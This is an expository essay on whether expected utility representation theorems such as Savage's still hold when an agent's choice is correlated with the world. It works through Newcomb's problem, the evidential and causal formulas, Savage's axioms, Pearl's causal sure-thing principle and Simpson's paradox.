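# Do expected utility representation theorems still apply when an agent's choice is correlated with the world?

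## What a representation theorem shows, and what Newcomb's problem puts in doubt

In decision theory, a representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, they match a ranking by expected utility. That is, there is some assignment of probabilities and utilities on which she always prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average utility. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out the approach in the 1920s, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it its classic form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Many philosophers have since treated such theorems as the foundation of expected utility theory, the orthodox account of how to choose under uncertainty.

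Savage's theorem assumes that the state of the world does not depend on what the agent does. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle, Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's choice is strong evidence about something that the choice cannot affect. "Does not depend" can then mean either that the choice does not affect the state or that it gives no evidence about the state, and the two readings lead to different choices. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational, and so about which version of expected utility a representation theorem ought to yield.

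### From preferences to numbers

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can do, a state is a way the world might be, and an outcome is what results from the two together. If the agent has a probability P(S) for each state S and a utility u for each outcome, then the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(S) · u(A, S)

that is, the sum over all the states of each state's probability times the utility of what A leads to in that state.

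An agent can usually report which of two options she prefers, but hardly anyone can report that a holiday is worth 0.75 units of utility. Representation theorems therefore start with preferences and derive the numbers from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the simplest case, which needs no probabilities. Suppose an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete (of any two options, she ranks at least one as high as the other) and transitive (if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then she ranks C at least as high as A). Then we can give every option a number so that whenever she prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher number.

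Those numbers show only the order of the options, so it makes no sense to average them. Suppose one pair of options has the numbers 2 and 4, and another pair has 0 and 5. A fifty-fifty chance over the first pair averages 3, and one over the second averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 leaves the order of the four options the same, but raises the second average to 5, which is higher than the first.

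A theorist needs preferences over gambles to assign utilities that can be meaningfully averaged. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, then Bangkok has utility 4. The zero and the unit are conventional, as they are for temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not. This method assumes that the agent values a lottery at its expected utility. A full representation theorem instead derives the expected utility form from axioms on the agent's preferences.

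### The parts of a theorem

The axioms are of two kinds. Normative axioms are conditions the theorist proposes as demands of rationality. Transitivity is the standard example. Its defenders argue that an agent who violates it by ranking B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, while strictly preferring A to C, will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay to get A back.

Structural axioms only make the preference ranking rich enough for the proof to work. For example, Savage's approach needs the agent to have preferences about "constant" acts, which produce the same outcome in every state. Another encyclopedia entry titled *Decision Theory* concedes that real agents can seldom perform such acts, but defends them as a useful idealization. Nobody thinks an agent is irrational for never having considered one. It is harder to say whether completeness is a structural axiom or a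 requirement of rationality. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to rank every pair of options. They ask only that the agent's existing preferences could be extended to a complete ranking without violating the other axioms.

The axioms imply an existence claim and a uniqueness claim. The existence claim is that some probability function and utility function together give expected utilities that rank the options as the agent does. The uniqueness claim limits how many such pairs there are. Typically, only one probability function works, and the utility function is fixed except for its zero and unit. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, calls the axioms and theorem together a "foundation" for a decision theory, and takes uniqueness to show that the two functions are not arbitrary. If many probability functions fitted the same preferences equally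 well, there would be little reason to read any one of them as the agent's degrees of belief.

The existence claim also depends on the formula for combining probability and utility into expected utility, and theorists have proved theorems for more than one formula. The formula above, which gives each state a single probability whatever the act, is the oldest. A simple mistake shows why anyone would want a different one.

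### The student who thinks studying is wasted effort

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that if she is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if she is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too. So she should not study. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts utilities to her options:

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
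| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying dominates studying, meaning that it is better in each column. Under the formula with one fixed probability p of passing, not studying comes out ahead by 4p + 6(1 − p), which is positive for every p. But the argument is plainly bad, since studying raises the chance of passing. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Then studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

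Her mistake was to treat passing as fixed while she chooses, when it depends on her choice. A state can depend on an act causally or evidentially. It depends causally if the act makes a difference to whether the state obtains. It depends evidentially, or is correlated with the act, if its probability given that act differs from its probability given another, whether or not the act influences it. Passing depends on studying in both ways, so we can't tell from her case which kind of dependence matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates evidential dependence without causal dependence using a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, because it suggests a bias towards heads, but the first toss has no effect on the second.

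### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, an agent's choice is evidence about the state of the world but does not affect it. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks the reader to imagine "a being in whose power to predict your choices you have enormous confidence". The agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The being has already predicted her choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and nothing she does now can change the contents.

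| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make, and let utility go by money. Armendt works out the answer on conditional probabilities. Given that the agent takes one box, the probability that it is full is 0.9. Given that she takes both, it is 0.1. So

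one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

and one-boxing wins by a long way.

Now do the sum with causal probabilities. The contents are already in place, so the probability that the box is full if she were to take one box is the same as the probability that it is full if she were to take both. Let that probability be q. Then

one box: q × 1,000,000

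both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000, and it makes no difference whether q is 0.01 or 0.99.

### The evidential and the causal formula

The first calculation is an instance of evidential decision theory, on which an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility computed from probabilities conditional on the act:

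V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A & S)

Here P(S | A) is the probability of the state given the act, which is P(S & A) divided by P(A). The formula reflects any correlation between act and state, whatever its source.

Causal decision theory tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility computed from what the act would bring about. It has several versions. The one that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981 uses dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present acts. Writing K for such hypotheses, Lewis's formula is

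U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A & K)

The probabilities of the K's are unconditional. They do not need to vary with the act, because each K already specifies all of the act's influence, and the agent cannot influence which K is true.

The two dependency hypotheses that matter in Newcomb's problem are that the opaque box holds a million whatever the agent does and that it is empty whatever she does. More hypotheses matter in the student's case. Suppose she gives probability 0.2 to passing either way, 0.1 to failing either way, and 0.7 to passing if and only if she studies. Studying is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) + 0.7 × (−2) = −0.6. Conditional probabilities gave the same figures. The two theories agree about her, as they do about most ordinary decisions, so her case doesn't help us choose between them.

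*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the dispute in a way that bears directly on Savage. Both camps can keep the old formula, with one probability per state, provided the states are independent of the acts, but they require different kinds of independence. One way to divide the possibilities in Newcomb's problem is into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". These states are evidentially independent of the act, since the predictor is right 90% of the time either way, and the old formula gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. But they are not causally independent of it, because if the million is in the box, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. If the states are instead "box full" and "box empty", they are causally independent of the act but evidentially dependent on it, and the old formula gives taking both boxes the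 higher expected utility. So requiring states to be independent of acts doesn't settle which choice is rational unless the kind of independence is specified.

### Why people accept each answer

One-boxers point to the results of people who have faced the predictor. Nearly all who took one box left with a million, and most who took both left with a thousand. The agent wants only money and can choose which group to join, so one-boxers think it would be odd to call the second group the rational one.

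Two-boxers reply that one-boxers got rich because their opaque boxes were full. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but it doesn't follow that buying a more expensive ticket is a way to get rich. An agent whose opaque box is full is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so she gives up $1,000 if she takes only that box. Or suppose a friend who wishes the agent well can see into the opaque box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether it is full or empty. The agent knows this before she hears the advice, so two-boxers conclude that she should follow it now.

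Lewis objects that the evidential formula commends "an irrational policy of managing the news" (*Causal decision theory*, reprinted as Lewis 1988). One-boxing is welcome news about the contents of the box but does not cause them to be there. Stalnaker, whose 1972 letter to Lewis first suggested a causal formula, remarks that someone who chose otherwise "could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts" (Stalnaker 1980). Causal decision theorists can still grant that an agent who expects to meet the predictor should train herself in advance to one-box, because the training would affect the prediction. But they deny that one-boxing is rational once the prediction has been made.

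The one-boxer compares how agents fare given each choice, while the two-boxer compares how this agent would fare under each choice with the contents held fixed. They disagree only about which comparison to use, and neither has a neutral premise to offer the other, so opinion has stayed split. Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they divided almost evenly over what it was. When Martin Gardner described the problem in *Scientific American* in 1973, his readers' letters favoured one box by 5 to 2, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Professional philosophers slightly favour taking both boxes. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% chose both and 31.2% chose one.

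### Newcomb's problem without a predictor

Newcomb's problem does not need a predictor with uncanny powers. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) describes two separated prisoners who may each take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Each prisoner's payoffs are those in Newcomb's table, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. If the two know that they are psychological twins, one prisoner's leaving his thousand is excellent evidence that the other will do the same, but has no effect on the other's choice. The evidential formula therefore favours leaving the thousand, while the causal formula favours taking it.

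The formulas can disagree even when one prisoner's choice is barely better than a coin toss as a guide to the other's. Lewis averages two probabilities, that the prisoners choose alike given that this one takes his thousand and that they choose alike given that he leaves it. If utility is proportional to money, the formulas disagree whenever that average exceeds 0.5005. Lewis adds that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

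Medical examples are more contentious. Suppose a smoker believes that smoking does no harm, and that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. On the evidential formula she seems to have reason to quit, because smoking is a sign of the gene, even though she believes quitting would not protect her. Ellery Eells, a defender of the evidential theory, answered that a rational agent knows her own desires. Once she has noticed the craving, smoking is no further evidence of the gene, so the formula no longer gives her a reason to quit. This reply works for agents with that much self-knowledge, but Lewis and others objected that a theory of rational choice should also cover agents who lack it.

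### Three questions about the theorems

Whether representation theorems still apply in such cases involves three questions. One is whether the axioms can hold at all. If the states are "box full" and "box empty", a one-boxer who prefers more money to less prefers a dominated act, and no choice of probabilities will make her preference fit a formula like Savage's. The same preference fits easily if the states are "prediction right" and "prediction wrong". So the answer may depend on what a theorist allows to count as a state.

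A further question is whether the theorem yields the right formula when its axioms do hold. A proof that preferences match the evidential formula won't satisfy someone who thinks rational agents two-box, just as a proof for the causal formula won't satisfy a one-boxer.

Even a theorem with the right formula may not give anyone a reason to follow that formula. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that one can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but that does not make it one. Similarly, an agent whose preferences fit an expected utility formula may have formed them without using it.

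## Savage's theorem and where it assumes acts and states are independent

Savage's theorem derives a probability function and a utility function from an agent's ranking of acts. None of its seven axioms mentions a relation between acts and states. The assumption that they are independent enters through the definition of an act and through axioms P2 and P3.

### Acts as functions from states to outcomes

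*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, a revised edition of the 1954 book) defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". An outcome, which Savage calls a "consequence", is anything that may happen to the person. In his example, a man is making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth may be rotten.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
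|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

Each row gives an outcome for every state, and Savage identifies the act with its row. Formally, an act is a function f from states to outcomes, and f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. Two acts with the same outcome in every state count as one act. If the man doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, Savage puts that uncertainty into the states, which gives four of them instead of two. If one decision may lead to another, the whole plan, such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", counts as a single act.

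Savage requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, including those she cannot perform as acts. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, states this requirement as an extra axiom, P0, and calls it the rectangular field assumption. The omelet problem has two states and six outcomes, so there are 36 functions, of which the agent can perform only three. One of the other 33 yields a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and destroys five good eggs if it is fine.

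### The seven axioms

The notation f ≽ g means that the agent likes f at least as much as g, and f ≻ g means that she strictly prefers f. An event is a set of states. The act (f if E, h if not) has f's outcomes in the states in E and h's outcomes in all other states. An outcome x can also stand for the constant act that produces x in every state.

P1 says that the ranking of acts is complete and transitive.

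P2 is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduces it with a businessman who is wondering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he buys. Savage treats this story as motivation only, since "knowing" is not a term of his theory. His formal axiom says that when two acts have the same outcomes outside E, it doesn't matter to their ranking what those shared outcomes are:

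(f if E, h if not) ≽ (g if E, h if not) exactly when (f if E, k if not) ≽ (g if E, k if not).

P2 lets us define conditional preference. The agent prefers f to g given E if she prefers (f if E, h if not) to (g if E, h if not), and P2 ensures that this preference does not depend on h. If she is indifferent between all acts given E, then E is null, meaning she treats it as virtually impossible.

P3 says that learning an event never changes the ranking of outcomes. If E is not null, then

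x ≽ y given E exactly when x ≽ y.

There seem to be easy counterexamples. Someone going on a picnic might prefer a bathing suit to a tennis racket, but prefer the racket after learning that there is no water nearby. Savage replies that owning a racket is not an outcome in his sense. The outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim.

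P4 says that the event on which an agent would rather stake a prize does not depend on the prize. If x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then

(x if A, y if not) ≽ (x if B, y if not) exactly when (x′ if A, y′ if not) ≽ (x′ if B, y′ if not).

P5 says that the agent cares about something: x ≻ y for at least one pair of outcomes.

P6 says that sufficiently small changes do not overturn a strict preference. If f ≻ g and x is any outcome, we can divide the states into finitely many events E₁, …, Eₙ such that, for each of them,

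(x if Eᵢ, f if not) ≻ g and f ≻ (x if Eᵢ, g if not).

The agent can imagine a long series of coin tosses, in which each sequence of heads and tails is so unlikely that changing an act's outcome in that case would not change her preference. P6 implies that there are infinitely many states, so the two-column tables in this section show only part of a larger decision problem.

P7 deals with acts that have infinitely many possible outcomes. If f ≽ g(s) given E for every state s in E, with each g(s) taken as a constant act, then f ≽ g given E. The same holds with the preferences reversed.

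P5 and P6 are structural axioms. Bradley also counts the rectangular field assumption and the completeness half of P1 as structural. He thinks only transitivity and P2 are unambiguous candidates for principles of rational preference.

Most of the debate about P2 concerns an example by the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 10 and $1 million on the rest. But if tickets 11 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble. This violates P2, since the only outcomes that changed are the ones the two options share. The choice doesn't affect which ticket comes up and is no evidence about it, so acts and states are independent here, and whatever is wrong with P2 in this example is separate from Newcomb's problem.

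### From bets to probabilities, and from probabilities to utilities

Savage does not ask people how likely they think things are. He offers them bets. Suppose a man has taken a brown egg and a white egg out of his icebox, and we offer him a dollar if he can name one that turns out to be good. If he stakes his chance of the dollar on the brown egg, he thinks it at least as likely to be good as the white one. In general, A is at least as likely as B for an agent if, for outcomes x ≻ y,

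(x if A, y if not) ≽ (x if B, y if not).

P4 ensures that the ranking of events doesn't depend on the choice of prizes. This ranking behaves as a ranking by probability should. For example, if C overlaps with neither A nor B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C". This follows from P2, because the two bets on the larger events have the same outcome if C occurs.

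To get numbers, Savage uses P6 to divide the set of all states into n pieces that are almost equally likely, for n as large as we please. "Almost" means that no collection of r pieces is more likely than any collection of r + 1 pieces. He then counts how many pieces can go together before their union is more likely than A. If the answer is 300 out of 1,000, the probability of A is about 0.3. As n grows, this fraction approaches a limit, and the limit is P(A). Savage proves that P is the only probability function that orders events as the agent does. (The uniqueness of the whole representation also depends on giving each outcome the same utility in every state.)

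Utilities come last. An act with finitely many possible outcomes now corresponds to a lottery, that is, a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The probability of x under f is the probability of the event that f yields x. Savage shows that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that correspond to the same lottery, and that her preferences over lotteries meet the conditions of an earlier theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. That theorem supplies a utility function u, fixed except for its zero and unit, such that she ranks acts by

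EU(f) = Σ P(f yields x) · u(x)

where the sum is over the outcomes. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

### One probability function for every act

This formula uses the same P for every act f, so it cannot give an event one probability if the agent performs f and another if the agent performs g.

Mathematically, the theorem holds for any ranking of functions that satisfies the axioms, whatever we take the states to be, so it doesn't require states to be independent of acts. We need independence when we treat the axioms as requirements of rationality. Suppose two treatments have the same price and side effects, but one cures more patients. If the states are "the patient recovers" and "the patient does not recover", the treatments have the same outcome in each state. By Savage's definition they are then the same act, so a doctor could not prefer the better one. Bradley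 makes the general point that how probable an act makes its outcomes normally matters, and that Savage's framework excludes this because it treats acts as just ordered sets of outcomes.

The bets must also be independent of the states. The man's stake on the brown egg reveals his opinion about the eggs because staking a dollar on an egg doesn't affect the egg. If people who bet on a candidate then campaigned for her, their bets would partly reflect how much they expected their campaigning to help her.

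Savage uses examples where independence is not in doubt, such as yesterday's temperature in Chicago or the tosses of a coin. Bradley explicitly requires states to be "causally and probabilistically independent of the action performed". In Newcomb's problem, the states "box full" and "box empty" are causally independent of the action but not probabilistically independent of it.

### Why a one-boxer violates the axioms

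If the states are "box full" and "box empty", two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each, and Savage's axioms therefore require the agent to prefer it. The argument uses a third act, Mix, which pays what two-boxing pays if the box is full and what one-boxing pays if it is empty.

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Mix | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

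Suppose the agent always prefers more money to less. Mix and one-boxing differ only if the box is full. By P3, she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 given that it is full, unless that event is null for her. By P2, the $0 that both acts pay if the box is empty makes no difference, so she prefers Mix to one-boxing. Mix and two-boxing differ only if the box is empty, and the same reasoning shows that she prefers two-boxing to Mix, unless "box empty" is null. If one of the events is null, she is indifferent at that step. They can't both be null, or she would be indifferent between all acts. By transitivity, she strictly prefers two-boxing to one-boxing.

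This is an instance of a general dominance theorem that Savage derives from his first three axioms without using probabilities. So the one-boxer can't defend herself by citing her confidence in the predictor, however high. Under this description of the states, if she prefers more money to less and has transitive preferences, she violates P2 or P3. She may still satisfy all the axioms if we describe the states differently.

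### When dominance reasoning fails

Nobody should accept P2 and P3 for every choice of states. Blackwell (2023), in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*, uses an example from the philosopher James Joyce. You park in a rough neighbourhood and a man offers to "protect" your car for $10. People who refuse always come back to a smashed windshield, which costs $400 to replace, and people who pay find their cars intact.

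| | Windshield broken | Windshield not broken |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$410 | −$10 |
| Don't pay | −$400 | $0 |

Refusing is $10 better in each column. But you will lose $400 if you refuse and $10 if you pay, so both evidential and causal decision theorists agree that you should pay. With these states, P2 and P3 rule out paying, just as they would rule out studying in the student's case.

Savage's businessman can run into the same trouble. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of the story, the election is for mayor and buying the property improves the Democrat's chances. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, adds that the businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city. Buying may then be a good deal once the winner is known, whoever it is, but a terrible deal beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buying is worth −90 if the Democrat wins and 10 if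 the Republican wins, while not buying is worth −100 and 0. Buying is better by 10 either way. But if it raises the Democrat's chances from 20% to 50%, buying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40, and not buying has an expected value of 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20.

Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal models, repairs the principle by adding a condition. He writes P(B | do(f)) for the probability of B if the agent brings f about by intervening. This can differ from the conditional probability P(B | f). His causal sure-thing principle covers only acts f and g for which

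P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)).

If someone prefers f to g knowing that B obtains, and also knowing that it does not, and this condition holds, then she should prefer f to g without knowing which. The proof takes one line. Let b be the shared probability. Then

EU(f) − EU(g) = b · [u(f, B) − u(g, B)] + (1 − b) · [u(f, not-B) − u(g, not-B)].

Both brackets are positive, so the sum is positive. If B had different probabilities under f and g, we would average with different weights for each act, and f could have the lower expected utility even though it is better in each case, as happened in the businessman example.

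The same arithmetic produces Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every subgroup reverses in the whole population. Pearl describes a case where smokers succeed at something more often than non-smokers among men and also among women, but less often overall. Here are some numbers that would do it:

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
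| Non-smokers | 56 of 80 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Smokers do worse overall because most of them are women, and women succeed less often in this population. If smoking causes the ten-point advantage within each sex, the success rate would be 55% if all 200 people smoked and 45% if none did, because half of them are men. So learning that someone smokes lowers our estimate of their chance of success, even though making them smoke would raise that chance.

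The mathematician Colin Blyth turned such data into a game. The player chooses either smokers or non-smokers, draws people at random until she gets one, and then bets a dollar that the person succeeded. With these figures she should choose non-smokers, which wins 60% of the time. But if she were told that the person was a man, she would rather have drawn a smoker, and likewise if she were told it was a woman. The informal sure-thing principle therefore wrongly recommends choosing smokers. Pearl's version does not apply, because the player's choice changes the probability of betting on a man from 20% to 80%. Blyth told Pearl that the game at first worried Savage, who later denied that it was a counterexample.

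Blyth's player affects whether she bets on a man, but a person who takes up smoking doesn't affect their own sex. Like the smoker, the agent in Newcomb's problem makes a choice that is correlated with a state it can't change. Pearl's condition therefore holds for "box full", and under his principle she should take both boxes. Jeffrey had proposed a stronger restriction, confining the sure-thing principle to states that are also probabilistically independent of acts. Pearl calls this "obviously an overkill", because it would rule out studies in which certain kinds of people are more likely to seek treatment.

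Pearl's proof doesn't refute the one-boxer, because it shows only that if we weight the cases by causal probabilities, dominance reasoning works whenever those probabilities are equal across acts. The proof would also go through if we replaced P(B | do(f)) with P(B | f), but the condition would then fail in Newcomb's problem, where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The proof does show that the sure-thing principle needs some condition of this sort. Zaffalon and Miranda (2021), in *The Sure Thing*, likewise deny that it is a principle of logic, and in causal settings they derive it from coherence and a causal independence condition.

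### Acts that nobody could perform

The derivation against the one-boxer used Mix, which is not one of her options, but the rectangular field assumption requires her to rank it. To rank Mix, an evidential decision theorist needs to know how likely the box is to be full given that she chooses it, and Nozick gives only the predictor's record with people who take one box or both.

It isn't easy to extend the story to include Mix. The agent could carry out Mix by looking inside the opaque box first, then taking both boxes if it is full and only the opaque box if it is empty. But the being fills the box only when it predicts one-boxing, so she would take both boxes whenever it predicted one-boxing and one box whenever it predicted two-boxing. Every prediction would be wrong, so no predictor could be right 90% of the time about someone who followed this plan. Alternatively, a machine could pay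 out the sums in Mix's row. Then she takes neither one box nor two, and there is no rule for what the being should put in the opaque box.

Suppose we stipulate a probability r that the box is full given Mix. If utility goes by money, the evidential formula values Mix at r × 1,001,000, one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. The axioms require Mix to be better than one-boxing and worse than two-boxing, and no value of r satisfies both requirements. If r is 0.9, Mix is worth 900,900, which is more than one-boxing but also more than two-boxing. If r is 0.1, Mix is worth 100,100, which is less than two-boxing but also less than one-boxing. So the one-boxer violates the axioms whatever r is, but which comparison violates them depends on r, which Nozick never specified.

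A causal decision theorist does not have this problem. The contents of the box are fixed, so she can use the same probability q for all three acts, and Mix falls between the other two, as the axioms require.

Critics objected to the rectangular field assumption, mainly to its constant acts, long before anyone applied it to Newcomb's problem. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that the omelet example requires an act that makes a good six-egg omelet out of five good eggs and a rotten one. The agent must also take this impossible act seriously enough to rank it alongside things that could really happen. The economist Robert Aumann raised a similar objection in a 1971 letter to Savage. Savage replied that such acts "serve something like construction lines in geometry", and that one can judge whether an act would be attractive without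 being able to perform it.

Bradley finds this unconvincing because the rectangular field assumption conflicts with P3. Someone may usually prefer £100 to a case of wine, but prefer the wine if inflation is high. To save P3, we can make the outcomes more specific, for example "£100 when inflation is low". But the rectangular field assumption then requires an act that produces this outcome in every state, including those where inflation is high. Life insurance raises the same problem. If the outcome is "payout and dead", the agent has to rank acts that give her this outcome in states where she is alive.

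Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough for the theorem, provided that one is better than the other and we only want to compare acts with finitely many outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention that theorists can also get a result like Savage's without the rectangular field assumption if they add other structure. But the trouble in Newcomb's problem comes from mixed acts, and Gaifman and Liu keep those. They let us "cut and paste" any two acts by taking one act's outcomes in some states and the other's in the rest, which is how we made Mix out of the agent's two real options. Constant acts don't cause this trouble, because an act that pays $1,000 whatever is in the box is easy to imagine and its value doesn't depend on the prediction.

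### Which lottery is one-boxing?

Starting with lotteries instead of states might seem to avoid all this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did so in the 1940s, in the theorem that Savage used for his last step. Their agent ranks lotteries whose probabilities are given and objective, like those of a roulette wheel, whereas Savage had to derive his probabilities from preferences.

Let pL + (1 − p)N be the compound lottery that yields lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. Besides completeness and transitivity, the theorem in its usual modern form has two axioms. Continuity says that if L ≻ M ≻ N, then for some p strictly between 0 and 1 the agent is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N. The other axiom says that for any N, and any p above 0,

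L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Like the sure-thing principle, this axiom requires the agent to ignore what two options have in common when comparing them. Economists call it "independence", but it does not concern whether states are independent of acts. If the agent's preferences satisfy all these axioms, she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

States don't appear anywhere in this theorem, so it can't assume that they are independent of acts. But to apply it to Newcomb's problem we have to decide which lottery each act is, and there are two candidates:

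| | Probabilities conditional on the act | One probability q for both acts |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.9 chance of $1,000,000, otherwise $0 | chance q of $1,000,000, otherwise $0 |
| Both boxes | 0.1 chance of $1,001,000, otherwise $1,000 | chance q of $1,001,000, otherwise $1,000 |

A one-boxer and a two-boxer can have the same preferences between lotteries. If a casino offered them the lotteries in the left-hand column, both might choose the upper one, and if it offered those in the right-hand column, both would choose the lower one. They can satisfy every axiom and have the same utility function, yet still choose differently in Newcomb's problem, because one thinks the left-hand column describes her options and the other thinks the right-hand column does. The axioms concern only preferences between lotteries, so we can't use them to decide who is right.

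Insisting on objective probabilities doesn't help. The figure of 0.9 is objective, since 90% of the people who take one box find a million in it. The two-boxer accepts this statistic but denies that she should use it as her probability when the contents of her own box are already settled.

Savage's theorem does settle the choice, because it uses the same P to convert every act into a lottery. If the states are "box full" and "box empty", one-boxing becomes a lottery with chance P(box full) of $1,000,000, and two-boxing becomes a lottery with the same chance of $1,001,000. These are the lotteries in the right-hand column, where q is P(box full).

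## Redescribing states or options so that independence returns

Savage's theorem counts against one-boxing in Newcomb's problem only if the states are "box full" and "box empty". The axioms don't determine what the states are, so anyone who wants to keep the theorem can look for another description of the problem in which acts and states are independent. They can divide the possibilities differently, define each state by what every act would bring about, or rank policies instead of acts.

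### "Prediction right" and "prediction wrong"

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

With these states, neither act dominates the other. Savage's formula then agrees with the evidential one, because an evidential decision theorist gives "right" the same probability of 0.9 whichever act she considers. She can also rank acts that are not on offer. A bookmaker could promise her any sum if the being predicted correctly and any other sum if it didn't, and she would use the same 0.9 to value every such promise. (P6 needs infinitely many states, but we can supply them by adding the results of irrelevant coin tosses.) So she can take one box and satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

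A causal decision theorist can't use one probability here. Let q again be the probability that the box is full. If she were to take one box, the prediction would be right only if the box is full, which has probability q. If she were to take both, it would be right only if the box is empty, which has probability 1 − q. So

one box: q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = q × 1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − q) × 1,000 + q × 1,001,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

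These are the values she got with "full" and "empty", and she still takes both boxes. But she has given the state "right" two different probabilities, which are equal only if q is one half, and Savage's formula allows only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does the same calculation, though its second line misprints $1,001,000 as $1,000,000.

Side bets make the difference visible. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, discusses cases where someone chooses an action and a bet together, such as boarding up a house and insuring it before a hurricane. Suppose our agent chooses her boxes and a $100 bet as a single package, and let q be 0.1, as it might be for someone who is nearly sure that she will take both boxes. The bet then adds these amounts to the value of the package:

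| | Evidential, one box | Evidential, both boxes | Causal, one box | Causal, both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if prediction right | $90 | $90 | $10 | $90 |
| $100 if box full | $90 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

The evidential theorist's price for a bet on "right" is the same whichever boxes come with it, but her price for a bet on "full" depends on the boxes. The reverse is true of the causal theorist. Savage's axioms fit whichever partition the agent treats as independent of her acts.

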